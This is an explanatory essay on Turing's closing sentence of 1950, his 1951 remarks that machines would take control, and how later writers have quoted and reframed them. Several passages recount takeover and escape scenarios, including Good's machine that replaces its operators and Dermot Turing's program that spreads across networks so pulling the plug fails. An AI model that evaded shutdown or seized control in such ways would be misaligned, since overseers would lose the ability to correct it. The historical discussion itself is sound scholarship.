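# Turing's closing sentence of 1950: "We can only see a short distance ahead..."

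## What was Turing talking about when he wrote the sentence?

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1912–1954) ended *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, his paper on whether machines can think, with a sentence that people who work on AI still quote. "We can only see a short distance ahead," he wrote, "but we can see plenty there that needs to be done." The philosophy journal *Mind* published the paper in October 1950, on pages 433 to 460. The sentence is a paragraph of its own on the last page, followed only by the bibliography. It concludes six pages of practical thinking about how to build a machine that learns, although it sounds like a general remark about the future when quoted alone.

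Turing had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936 and helped design a codebreaking machine at Bletchley Park during the war. By 1950 he was at Manchester University, where engineers had built the first stored-program digital computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players and tries to tell which is which. In Turing's first version, a man pretends to be a woman. He then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. Turing sets up the game in sections 1 to 3, explains what a digital computer is in sections 4 and 5, and answers nine objections in section 6, including ones about the soul, Gödel's theorem and telepathy. In section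 7, "Learning Machines", he discusses how to build a machine that could play the game well. His friend Robin Gandy, quoted in the philosopher Jack Copeland's introduction to the paper in *The Essential Turing* (2004), said that Turing wrote it quickly and enjoyed himself. Gandy called the paper propaganda, intended to make people take seriously the idea that computers could do more than calculate.

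### Sixty programmers, fifty years

Section 7 opens with Turing admitting that he has "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views, and that if he had, he would not have gone to such trouble over the mistakes in other people's. He offers two comparisons instead. Most minds, he suggests, are like an atomic pile below critical size, in which a neutron from outside causes a small disturbance that dies away. An idea put into such a mind produces, on average, less than one idea in return. In a few "super-critical" minds, one idea sets off a whole theory, and Turing asks whether a machine could be super-critical too. He also compares the mind to an onion. Each function of the mind that we can explain mechanically is a skin to peel away in search of the real mind underneath, and perhaps the last skin has nothing in it. Turing called these comparisons "recitations tending to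 produce belief" and didn't claim that either proved anything.

Turing thought that real support for his view could only come from waiting until the end of the century and then trying the game. He then asked, "What steps should be taken now if the experiment is to be successful?" Bernardo Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, reads this as a call to arms for research into learning machines, and observes that the passage has had little attention. It deserves more because it helps explain the closing sentence. The "needs to be done" on page 460 refers back to the "steps" on page 455, and the pages in between give Turing's answer.

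Turing began with the hardware the machine would need, and he expected engineers to make the necessary improvements. Estimates of the brain's storage ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, or bits. Turing favoured the low end and thought most of that storage held visual impressions. He said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ bits (about 125 megabytes) to play the imitation game satisfactorily, "at any rate against a blind man". He put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at twice that. The Manchester computer held about 165,000 bits, roughly a six-thousandth of the 10⁹, though he thought 10⁷ was practicable with the techniques of the day. Speed hardly worried him, since the computer parts that corresponded to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

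So the difficulty lay in writing the program. Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day, which means that on his own he would have needed some 2,700 years to fill 10⁹. He imagined about sixty workers keeping at it steadily for the fifty years that remained, and the sum comes out almost exactly:

60 workers × 1,000 digits × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits

This estimate assumes that nobody takes Sundays off or makes mistakes. Turing wrote that the scheme might work "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". Stephen Muggleton, in *Alan Turing and the development of Artificial Intelligence*, remarks that anyone who had debugged programs on the early computers, as Turing had, knew how much ends up there. Turing concluded, "Some more expeditious method seems desirable."

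### A machine that goes to school

The quicker method is to write a small program and teach it the rest. Turing reasons that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He therefore proposes a child machine, a program that simulates a child's mind and is then educated. He compares a child's brain to a new notebook from the stationer's, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hopes that so little mechanism will be easy to program. As a first approximation, educating the machine should take as much work as educating a human child, which is less than the 3,000 working years of the sixty programmers.

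Turing does not expect anyone to get the child machine right the first time. An experimenter would have to build one, teach it, see how well it learned, then try another and see whether it did better. Turing compares this process to evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hopes the process will be faster than evolution, because survival of the fittest is a slow way of measuring advantages. Evolution also relies on random mutations, whereas an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a mutation to fix it.

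Turing thought the machine could not go to an ordinary school, because it would have no legs, so it couldn't be asked to fill the coal scuttle, and the other children would make fun of it. But the example of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, showed that education can work as long as teacher and pupil can somehow communicate in both directions. Turing considers reward and punishment first, and he defines them without assuming that the machine feels anything. A punishment signal makes the machine less likely to repeat what it just did, and a reward signal makes it more likely. He had taught one child machine a few things this way, though by a method "too unorthodox" to count as a real success. Copeland thinks Turing meant the experiments in his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, which used a machine that existed only on paper.

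Rewards and punishments convey little information. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the pupil receives at most about one bit from each reward or punishment. Turing wrote that a child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, "would probably feel very sore indeed". At one signal a second, day and night, conveying 10⁹ bits would take nearly thirty-two years.

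The teacher therefore also needs an "unemotional" channel, such as a symbolic language for giving orders. Turing sketches how this might work in a machine that automatically carries out any command it has classed as well established. When the teacher tells the machine to do its homework, the machine stores as an established fact that the teacher said so. Another fact it has already stored is that everything the teacher says is true. Combining the two facts makes the command itself well established, so the machine starts the homework.

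Turing leaves open how much logic to build into the child machine at the start. It could be as simple as possible, or it could have a complete system of inference. Muggleton reads Turing as recommending a machine that learns with logic and background knowledge, over both hand programming and learning from scratch. That is Muggleton's own line of research, and Turing is less decided than this reading suggests, since he introduces the choice by saying that "opinions may vary".

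Turing then writes that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. People who use a computer for calculation want a clear picture of its state at each moment, but they give that up with a learning machine. A present-day reader will probably see this as a safety problem, but Turing used it to answer an objection. Ada Lovelace had written in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do whatever we know how to order it to perform, and later critics took this to mean that a machine can do nothing else. Turing replies that this view "appears strange" if the teacher doesn't know what is happening inside the pupil. He had already allowed for such machines in section 3, where he wanted to admit devices that work even though their builders cannot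 satisfactorily describe how.

His last piece of advice is to include a random element. He treats learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, and illustrates the search with the puzzle of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits (the answer is 81). One can start at 51 and work upwards, or guess at random until a number works. Working upwards avoids trying the same number twice, but there may be a long stretch with no solutions to get through first. Turing prefers the random method because a great many behaviours would probably satisfy a teacher, and he points out that evolution uses it too.

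### Chess or English

In the last full paragraph, just before the closing sentence, Turing hopes that machines "will eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields" and asks which fields to start with. He says many people favour something very abstract, like chess. Another option is to give the machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it to understand and speak English the way people teach a child, by pointing at things and naming them. Turing says he doesn't know which is right and thinks "both approaches should be tried".

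Gonçalves recounts that in his 1948 report, Turing called learning languages the most impressive and most human field for a machine, but it seemed to depend too much on sense organs and locomotion, so he settled for chess. In the second half of 1949 he met opposition in Manchester. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi dismissed chess because a machine can play any game whose rules someone can specify, and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued that speech separates people from animals. Gonçalves sees the conversational game of 1950 as a concession to both men. If so, Turing brought chess back as an option in the paper's final paragraph.

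Later readers have taken the two approaches to stand for larger divisions. Copeland sees in them the split between AI that works through a screen and AI that learns through a body in the world, and he cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks's complaint that researchers long ignored the second. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, in The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *The Turing Test, 1950*, applies "both approaches" to explicit programming and learning. Copeland's reading is closer to Turing's text, because by page 460 Turing has already argued that programming an adult mind by hand would take too long, and he only has to settle where to begin.

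Grammatically, "there" refers to the short distance ahead that we can see, and Turing had spent the previous five pages describing work to be done there. Somebody had to write a child program, find a way of teaching it that conveyed more than punishments and rewards, keep the versions that learned well, and try teaching machines both chess and English. He did not list keeping the machine under control. The paper's bibliography does begin with the machine chapters of Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, and within about a year Turing would tell a Manchester audience to expect machines to take control, but he brought neither idea into section 7. The 1950 paper does address dread of thinking machines, in what Turing calls the "Heads in the Sand" objection, but he finds the argument too slight to need refuting and recommends consolation instead, perhaps in the transmigration of souls.

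### How short is a short distance?

Turing's closing sentence says we can see only a short distance ahead, but earlier in the paper he had made two long-range predictions. On page 442 he forecast that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers, with a storage of about 10⁹, to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. He also believed that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

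The forecast and the closing sentence are more consistent than they first appear. Turing presented the forecast as a conjecture, and he defended conjectures because they "suggest useful lines of research". He was confident about where the work would lead but unsure how simple to make the child machine, how to teach it, and which field to begin with. His modesty on page 460 is about these questions of method, and it seems genuine.

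He was also more cautious about a harder version of the game. In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, he expected it to take "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot relates in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. Proudfoot calls it a myth that Turing predicted a machine would pass his test around the year 2000. She is right if we distinguish the test from his prediction. The five minutes and the 70 per cent belong to the prediction, as *Who are you?* (2026) also points out. The standard for the test itself is higher, since the interrogator should go wrong as often with the machine as with the man pretending to be a woman.

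Of the two starting points, machines succeeded at chess first. IBM's Deep Blue won a match against the world champion in 1997, within the fifty years, by searching enormous numbers of positions, with little that Turing would have called schooling. English took longer, and machines learned it without sense organs or anyone pointing at things and naming them. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn it mainly from statistical patterns in text, with some training by reward. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, counts it as a scientific discovery that a machine can master language from patterns of use.

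The forecast came true about twenty-five years late. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, describe five-minute games, first reported in 2025, in which OpenAI's GPT-4.5 played an introverted young person who knew internet culture. Interrogators picked out the real human 27 per cent of the time, well under Turing's ceiling of 70. Without the persona, they were right 64 per cent of the time, still under the ceiling. But they were right only 77 per cent of the time against ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, so the bar on page 442 was never very high. Longer games are harder for the machine. Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, set no time limit, and only one participant misidentified the older GPT-4. By May 2026 judges were doing worse in long games, at least in Finnish. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence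 in Context*, let their games with ChatGPT 5.2 run for 30 to 100 minutes, and of 36 judges, 17 chose correctly, 16 chose the machine and 3 could not decide.

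## Did Turing warn in 1951 that machines would take control?

Around 1951, Turing told an audience in Manchester that, assuming people could build intelligent machines, they would have to expect the machines to take control at some stage. He proposed nothing to prevent this. Many people now read the remark as an early warning about AI. Others think he was making fun of such warnings, and some of his contemporaries had already wondered how seriously to take him.

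### Two talks that writers mix up

Turing's remark about machines taking control comes from "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", one of two talks he gave in this period about the future of thinking machines. It is harder to date than the other talk, "Can Digital Computers Think?", which he gave on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May 1951. Strachey's letter to A.M. Turing (1951) establishes that date, because the computer scientist Christopher Strachey wrote it the same day, immediately after hearing the broadcast.

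In his introduction to Turing's *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Copeland describes it as a contribution to *The '51 Society*, a BBC Home Service discussion programme produced at the BBC's Manchester studio. Each week a guest gave a presentation and a panel discussed it. The regular panellists included Max Newman, the professor of mathematics who had brought Turing to Manchester, and Michael Polanyi, who had dismissed machine chess in 1949. The programme was named after the year it began but ran for several years, so the talk cannot be dated from the name. Copeland and the archivists at King's College, Cambridge, both date the talk "c. 1951".

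King's College holds two versions of *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* in one envelope and another typescript of the talk in a separate folder. The text probably first appeared in Sara Turing's 1959 biography of her son, *Alan M. Turing*, published by Heffer. The journal *Philosophia Mathematica* printed it in 1996, and Copeland included it and the May broadcast as separate chapters in *The Essential Turing*. A recording might have shown whether Turing was joking, but according to The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook, nobody kept one of the May broadcast, and no recording of his voice has ever turned up.

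### The last paragraph of the '51 Society talk

Most of the '51 Society talk repeats ideas from the pages before the closing sentence of the 1950 paper. Turing disputes the claim that "You cannot make a machine to think for you", and again proposes a simple machine that learns from experience. He adds one new idea, which he calls "indexes of experiences". The machine would keep an ordered list of situations it had been in, what it had done in each, and whether the result was good or bad.

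A teacher could speed up the machine's learning by choosing its experiences, but Turing thought a teacher could take this too far. In a passage that Gonçalves quotes in *Passed the Turing Test* (2024), Turing says that arranging the experiences so that the machine automatically grew into a planned form would be "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as hiding a man inside. He wanted to prove that a machine could think, and a machine that merely turned out as planned would prove little. His worry here was that people would determine too much of what a machine became.

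In the final paragraph, Turing asks his listeners to assume "for the sake of argument" that intelligent machines are a genuine possibility, and he considers the consequences of building them. There would be great opposition, unless religious toleration has advanced a long way since Galileo. Intellectuals would also object, because they would be "afraid of being put out of a job". Turing thinks they would probably be wrong, since there would be "plenty to do" in trying to understand what the machines were saying and in keeping one's own intelligence up to their standard. (The wording here varies a little between printings.) Once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Turing concludes that "we should have to expect the machines to take control" at some stage,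 much as Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* describes.

The word "plenty" also occurs in the closing sentence of 1950, where it refers to the work of building and teaching a machine. In the talk, the machines already exist, and "plenty" describes what is left for people to do, which is to try to follow the machines' conversation. If the usual panel was in the studio, Turing was telling a group of professors that they would still have work, but as students struggling to keep up. Neither text includes keeping the machines under control as part of the work.

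Modern readers can also misread "we should have to expect", which in Turing's English means "we would have to expect". He is drawing a conclusion from his assumption and isn't advising anyone to prepare. But he believed the assumption himself. He had spent the rest of the talk arguing that people could build machines that imitate the human mind very closely, so "for the sake of argument" is a courtesy to listeners who weren't convinced.

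Turing argues only that machines that never die and can learn from each other will get far ahead of us and therefore take control. He doesn't explain why a cleverer machine would want control or how it would get it. He gives no date, doesn't say whether people would be worse off, and suggests no safeguard.

### Butler's machines

*Erewhon* (1872) is a satire about a traveller who finds a country with hardly any machinery. Three of its chapters present "The Book of the Machines", a treatise that had persuaded the inhabitants, centuries earlier, to destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years. The treatise argues that machines are evolving as animals did, only much faster, and that they gain power by being useful. People come to depend on them and spend more and more of their lives looking after them, until the machines that served them have become their masters. No machine has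 to rebel for this to happen. If Turing meant the reference precisely, he was talking about a gradual loss of control through dependence, although he expected the machines' intelligence to overtake ours quickly.

Turing had known Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* since his teens. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes Sara Turing's recollection that her son was particularly fond of the book, and her guess that it first set him thinking about building an intelligent machine. The paper also describes a letter to *The Times* from June 1949, written after Turing had told the newspaper that machines might eventually compete with the human intellect on equal terms. In it, Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk, urged "responsible scientists" to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme. Otherwise, he thought, people might have to guard themselves against hostile machines as the Erewhonians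 did. Turing may have been answering this criticism when he later cited *Erewhon* himself.

Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* is the first entry in the bibliography of the 1950 paper, directly below the closing sentence. It comes first because the list is alphabetical, with Church and Gödel next. Turing misdates the novel to 1865 and never mentions Butler in the body of the paper. The entry shows that he had the idea of a machine takeover in mind in 1950, but it isn't evidence that "needs to be done" hints at one.

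Butler would have fitted under the "Heads in the Sand" objection, the second of the nine that Turing answers. It holds that the consequences of machines thinking would be "too dreadful", so "Let us hope and believe that they cannot do so." Turing says few people put it so openly, but it affects "most of us who think about it at all". He says we would like humans to be necessarily superior, because then we would be in no danger of losing our "commanding position". He expects the feeling to be strongest in intellectuals, who value thinking more than others do and base their belief in human superiority on it.

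When Turing replies that such people need consolation more than refutation, he is dismissing only the argument that machines *cannot* think because we would hate it if they did. One can reject that as wishful thinking and still believe that the consequences would be dreadful. People who work on AI safety also start from the possibility of dreadful consequences, but they conclude that we should take precautions, and none of the nine objections Turing answers makes that argument.

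Turing discussed an earlier version of the objection in his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*. He called the unwillingness to accept intellectual rivals "purely emotional" and doubted that any argument could overcome it, but he thought "the actual production of the machines would probably have some effect" (quoted by Gonçalves).

### The BBC talk

Turing came closer to a warning in his BBC talk of May 1951. He said that a thinking machine might turn out to be cleverer than its makers, "and then where should we be?" People might manage to keep such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but he thought that even then "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He compared this with the possibility that the pig or the rat might supersede us. Hardly anyone disputes that possibility in theory, he said, but we have stopped worrying about it because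 we have lived with pigs and rats for so long without their getting much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was much closer. If it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, which made it "remote but not astronomically remote" and "certainly something which can give us anxiety".

This passing remark is the only mention in either talk of a way to restrain machines. Turing granted that switching them off might work but said that we would feel humbled anyway, so the harm he described was mostly to human pride. He added that speakers on this subject usually offer "a grain of comfort" by naming some human characteristic that no machine could ever imitate, and that he could offer none. He hoped that nobody would put much effort into giving machines human bodies, which he thought would be as unpleasant as artificial flowers.

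The two talks also address different questions about timing. In the BBC talk, Turing gives an extremely loose estimate of when superior machines might arrive. In the '51 Society talk, he says how quickly machines would surpass humans once they had started to think, but not when they would start. Combining lines from the two talks can produce a forecast that Turing never made.

### Prophecy, mockery or satire

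The computer scientist Stuart Russell takes the passage about control literally. In the abstract of his lecture *How Not to Destroy the World with AI*, he writes that Turing predicted that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) would lead to machines taking control. He thinks Turing was "right to express concern but wrong to think that doom is inevitable", and argues for a new kind of AI that is provably beneficial to people.

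"Predicted" is fair enough, given that Turing believed his own assumption, but "doom" is harder to support. Turing never says what the machines would do with their control. The words "danger" and "anxiety" come from the BBC talk, where he also considers the possibility that we stay in control. He doesn't discuss whether anything could be done, which a reader could attribute to fatalism, indifference or a lack of airtime.

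*AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk, includes the passage. Luke Muehlhauser, who posted it as lukeprog, then ran the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from advanced AI. His heading for 1951 is "Potentially rapid transition from machine intelligence to machine takeover". This wrongly attaches the speed to the takeover, because Turing said that machines would soon outstrip us and that they would take control "at some stage". The quotation also omits the opening assumption, the joke about intellectuals and the reference to Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, which makes the passage sound graver than it does in full. The last omission is odd, since the timeline begins with an 1863 essay in which Butler calls for "war to the death" against machines.

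Muehlhauser deliberately left the 1950 paper, which contains the closing sentence, out of his timeline of early statements about AI risk because he judged that it concerned only the possibility of AI. The timeline does include later calls for safeguards by the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war. In 1959 Good wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". By 1970 he was arguing that a power switch would not be enough, because a machine could recommend its own operators and later replace them with robots. He wanted an association to study the problem.

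Diane Proudfoot takes the other side in *Mocking AI Panic* (2015), an article for IEEE Spectrum. She describes newspapers of the 1940s that told readers "the controlled monster" could become "the monster in control". She thinks Turing responded to this panic with "gentle mockery", following Butler, who she thinks was ridiculing opponents of the machine age. She allows that the humour had a serious edge and that Turing seemed almost to welcome the humbling of the human race. His mention of the pig and the rat supports her reading, as does the tone of nearly everything he said in public about machines. In 1949 he told *The Times* that "a sonnet written by a machine will be better appreciated by another machine".

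Her case is weaker on the passage about control itself. She quotes "next millennium" from the BBC talk, then writes "And then, he said" and quotes the line about control, which comes from the '51 Society talk. *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, an Oxford University Press blog post, offers the same interpretation and goes further. According to the post, Turing signalled that he was being ironic by citing *Erewhon*, and then added the line about the pig and the rat, but these remarks come from different talks. A joke is weak support for the post's conclusion that nobody needs to plan for a dystopia or a utopia yet, and that perhaps nobody ever will.

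Butler's name is also hard to treat as a signal of irony because readers disagree about whom Butler was mocking. Proudfoot says it was the enemies of machinery. Gonçalves thinks Butler used *The Book of the Machines* to satirise Darwin, but also to explore seriously whether life might itself be a kind of mechanism. Someone who cites a satire may also believe the thing it satirises. Turing had argued in public for years that machines could surpass us, so if he was only mocking that idea, he was mocking his own argument.

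Gonçalves takes a position between reading Turing's remarks as prophecy and reading them as mockery, and calls them "irony with a point". On this reading, Turing could both expect machines to overtake us and enjoy the discomfort of the people who would mind most. The best evidence Gonçalves has is that Turing kept aiming at the same people. In 1947 Turing said that the "masters" were liable to be replaced as well as the servants. In 1948 he wrote that intellectual people had more to lose from a rival than others did, and in 1950 he expected them to be the keenest to put their heads in the sand. In the '51 Society talk he described them as afraid for their jobs. Denis Williams, a friend from King's, remembered that with Turing "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled", which fits this reading better than either of the others.

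The rest of Gonçalves's interpretation is more speculative. He thinks Turing had a utopia in mind, in which individuals would raise their own child machines and intelligence would no longer be a source of power for a few. The evidence that individuals would own the machines is slight, and includes Newman's memory of Turing imagining proud owners repeating the funny thing their machine said that morning. In his 2024 article, Gonçalves describes Turing's vision as partly a warning against "our anthropocentrism and over-dominant place in nature". That is closer to the BBC talk, in which the whole species feels humbled, and it makes Turing's warning one about human conceit. The utopia fits the '51 Society talk less well, because Turing ends it with the machines in control and says nothing about them sharing control with ordinary people.

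## Who has quoted the sentence since, and how accurately?

Most people who quote Turing's closing sentence use it to say that AI research still has a long way to go, which is close to what he meant. A few quote it alongside his 1951 remarks about machines overtaking us, so that what "needs to be done" becomes making AI safe. Nearly all quote the words exactly or almost exactly, so the change in meaning comes mainly from the surrounding text.

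### Still plenty to do

Students of AI are most likely to have met the sentence as a paraphrase in the field's standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The last chapter of the third edition (2010) ends by remarking that AI has made great progress but that Turing's final sentence is still valid. Its version begins "We can see only a short distance ahead" and ends "much remains to be done". "Remains" suits a textbook that has just spent a thousand pages on what people have already done better than it would have suited Turing, who was looking forward to work that hardly anyone had started.

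Stephen Muggleton quoted the sentence correctly twice in 2012, the centenary of Turing's birth. In slides from that August, he gave it its own page, headed as the conclusion of the 1950 paper. In his article of the same title, he opened his conclusion with the sentence and added that Turing's vision was "far from myopic", because Turing had foreseen many of the problems that would occupy AI researchers for fifty years. Muggleton considered one challenge from section 7 of Turing's paper "still entirely open", namely building a "super-critical" machine that would respond to a single idea with a whole theory. He thought such a machine would need a huge stock of background knowledge and suggested the World Wide Web as a source.

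The comics writer Jim Ottaviani used the sentence as an epitaph for Turing. He and the artist Leland Purvis had made a comic about Turing, *The Imitation Game*, and when its online run ended in June 2014, he posted the sentence in G.T. Labs' *Alan Turing on the future* (2014). Underneath he wrote, "If only that future had included many more years of Turing". Turing died less than four years after the paper came out, so here the "short distance ahead" also means the rest of his life.

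Martyn Thomas (2017) quoted the last two paragraphs of the paper in full in *Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture at Gresham College in London. The closing sentence therefore came right after Turing's choice between chess and English, so the audience could tell what kind of work he had in mind. Thomas later discussed safety, but in connection with a different passage, where Turing says that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant" of what is happening inside it. Turing thought the teacher could still predict the machine's behaviour "to some extent", and Thomas said that this phrase raised a problem researchers had yet to solve. He connected it with a list of open questions that the Royal Society had published that April, including how to build systems whose results people can understand, how to verify them, and how to protect them from cyber-attack.

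This is a sounder link between the 1950 paper and AI safety than the closing sentence, because a teacher's ignorance of the machine is a safety problem whether or not Turing worried about it.

In June 2019, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, marked 107 years since Turing's birth. The notice, University of Southampton's *This Pride Jubilee month we're commemorating 107 years since Alan Turing was born* (2019), quotes the sentence exactly and correctly explains that Turing was talking about the challenge of developing machines that can think. It then commits the Institute to "tackling the plenty that needs to be done" so that data science and AI change the world for the better. This extends Turing's words from getting a machine to think at all to making sure the results do some good. That goal includes safety but is broad enough to cover almost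 anything the Institute might want to study.

Dame Stephanie Shirley, who founded one of Britain's first software companies and was the first woman to be president of the British Computer Society, quoted the sentence in an article for the society. She wrote that we may now be able to see further than Turing could, but that there is "still much to be done" in the field he helped to found. She left out the word "there", so her version reads "plenty that needs to be done". This small omission changes the meaning, because "there" places the work within the short distance we can see, and without it the work can be anything the reader thinks is important.

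Later in the article, Shirley asks whether AI will cause mass unemployment, whether we have handed too many decisions to machines, and how all the computing affects the environment. She supposes that Turing, if he were alive, "might also sound a note of caution", but she doesn't use his closing sentence to support her worries. She imagines him recalling the story of Pygmalion, whose statue came to life. In George Bernard Shaw's version, the professor finds that the woman he has remade has a will of her own. Turing had in fact expressed caution in his BBC talk.

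The most recent of these uses is also one of the closest to Turing's meaning. *Quote of the day by Alan Turing* (Keumars Afifi-Sabet, 2026), published by the technology site TechRadar on 20 July 2026, quotes the sentence exactly and presents it as "key guidance on the road to building AI". Turing was writing about building AI, but "guidance" overstates it, because the sentence contains no advice. His advice is in the five pages before it.

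### Huw Price's essay

The philosopher Huw Price (2016), in *We need the best of human intelligence to make the best of artificial intelligence*, used the sentence to argue for work on the dangers of AI and on its long-term future. Price was academic director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which had just opened in Cambridge. *Aeon* published the essay first, and *The Long + Short* reprinted it on 28 October 2016.

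Price began by saying that most AI specialists think machines will more likely than not reach human-level intelligence this century. They might then go much further, because a machine doesn't have to fit through a birth canal or run on the twenty watts that power a brain. People had speculated about this for generations, but Price thought that researchers had since made real progress in understanding how intelligence works, and that AI had become valuable enough to attract huge investment. He thought we had to get the transition right the first time, since we would not be "coming this way again".

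Price welcomed an open letter, signed by thousands of AI researchers and others, that called for research to make AI safe and beneficial. He also welcomed a new partnership between Google, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. But he thought that safety and short-term effects such as job losses were only part of the problem. He borrowed a comparison from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. If humanity were leaving for space in a fleet of giant ships, we would want the ships to be controllable and the passengers to have food and housing, but we would also want to know where the fleet was going. Price thought we knew very little about which long-term futures with AI would be good, or how to steer towards them, and that only a "peculiarly insouciant optimist" would wait and see.

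At this point Price introduces Turing as a far-sighted writer "who saw this coming". He first quotes the line from the '51 Society talk about machine thinking soon outstripping "our feeble powers", but leaves out the later line about machines taking control. Then he quotes the closing sentence word for word. He says we are now well beyond Turing's horizon but still have "pressing questions" to answer, and we have even more reason than Turing had to think that what lies ahead "could be very big indeed". In the next paragraph he calls making thinking machines safe and beneficial one of the great challenges of the century, too large for any single institution, company or country.

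Price gives both texts their usual dates and never claims that Turing wrote the closing sentence about safety. But he quotes the later text first, so his readers reach "plenty there that needs to be done" already thinking about machines that have overtaken us. In 1950 Turing was unsure how simple to make the child machine and what to teach it, while Price is unsure where intelligent machines will take us and whether we will like it there, a question Turing didn't ask in section 7. Price's case doesn't depend on the quotation, though, because anyone persuaded by the fleet of ships already has a reason to want this work done.

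### The nephew's warning

Michael Baxter put the two texts together more abruptly in Information Age's *Alan Turing's nephew issues warning about artificial intelligence*, his report of a conference talk by Sir John Dermot Turing. Sir John argued that AI so far consisted of separate programs for jobs such as recognising faces or helping Amazon sell things, and that these could not take over the planet. But he expected someone to invent a "super algorithm" that joined them all together, much as Darwin had combined the scattered ideas of earlier naturalists into one theory.

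He said that academics usually reply that one could pull out the plug. He thought this would fail because a program that could communicate with other computers would spread around the world as soon as it existed. His uncle had suggested in the BBC talk that turning off the power might keep machines subservient, but a computer in 1951 was confined to one room. He therefore thought people had to work out how to control such a program before anyone invented it. He complained that a textbook used in 1,300 universities had only one section on the ethics and risks of AI. This was the third edition of Russell and Norvig, which ends with the paraphrase of Turing's closing sentence.

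Baxter ends his article with two quotations from Alan Turing, the line about machines taking control, which he dates to 1951, and the closing sentence, which he attributes to the 1950 paper. He doesn't say whether Turing's nephew, Dermot Turing, had quoted either of them. The dates are correct, but the quotations come just after Dermot Turing urges us to "seize control over our own destiny". In that context, and after the line about machines taking control, the work that needs to be done can hardly mean anything except controlling the machines. Price explained how he got from what Turing could see ahead to what we can see now, but Baxter puts one quotation after the other without explanation.

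Baxter's wording is also the least accurate of the direct quotations. Like Shirley, he leaves out "there". He also writes "can see only" where Turing wrote "can only see", which doesn't change the meaning. Russell and Norvig use the same word order, so he may have been remembering their version. At the top of the article he quotes Turing's 1949 remark to *The Times* that machines might eventually compete with the human intellect on equal terms, but with "compute" in place of "compete".

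PauseAI's *Quotes* quotes Turing only from 1951. It opens with his lines about machines outstripping us, sharpening their wits on one another and taking control, followed by warnings from Samuel Butler, I. J. Good and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Like Muehlhauser's timeline, it leaves out Turing's opening assumption and his joke about intellectuals. It also leaves out the 1950 closing sentence, which makes sense because PauseAI wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, and in that sentence Turing looks forward to how much there is to do.

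There is no well-documented case of an AI company or a safety research agenda using the closing sentence, as a motto or otherwise.

### Lines that Turing probably never wrote

A slide in the University of Iowa's 2024 presentation *From Nothing to Everything* joins the closing sentence to another that isn't in the 1950 paper, and credits both to Turing. In the added sentence, a computer that passed itself off as a person "would deserve to be called intelligent".

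The mix-up may come from a list of quotations in MacTutor's *Alan Turing*, a page on the University of St Andrews' history of mathematics site. The list has the same two sentences, consecutively and in the same order. A note below the second gives its source as Turing's "paper on the Turing test". The first has no source listed, so someone copying the pair could easily think the note covers both.

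The extra sentence also sets a much lower standard than the imitation game does. If deceiving one human were enough, the chatbot ELIZA would have counted as intelligent long ago. Turing avoided saying when a machine deserves to be called intelligent.

Shirley makes a similar mistake in her article, crediting Turing with a saying that people of whom nobody expects much sometimes achieve what nobody else could have thought of. The line comes from the script of the 2014 film *The Imitation Game*, which is unrelated to Ottaviani's comic of the same title.

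### Moving 1951 into 1950

Stuart Russell gave the BBC's Reith Lectures, an annual series of radio talks, in 2021. He was the first computer scientist to give them, according to *Stuart Russell*, a notice from CHAI, his research centre in Berkeley. He gave the first of his four lectures at the Alan Turing Institute and called it "The Biggest Event in Human History", a phrase that Price had quoted from him in 2016. A journalist who was in the audience wrote about the series in Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?*, published on 22 December 2021.

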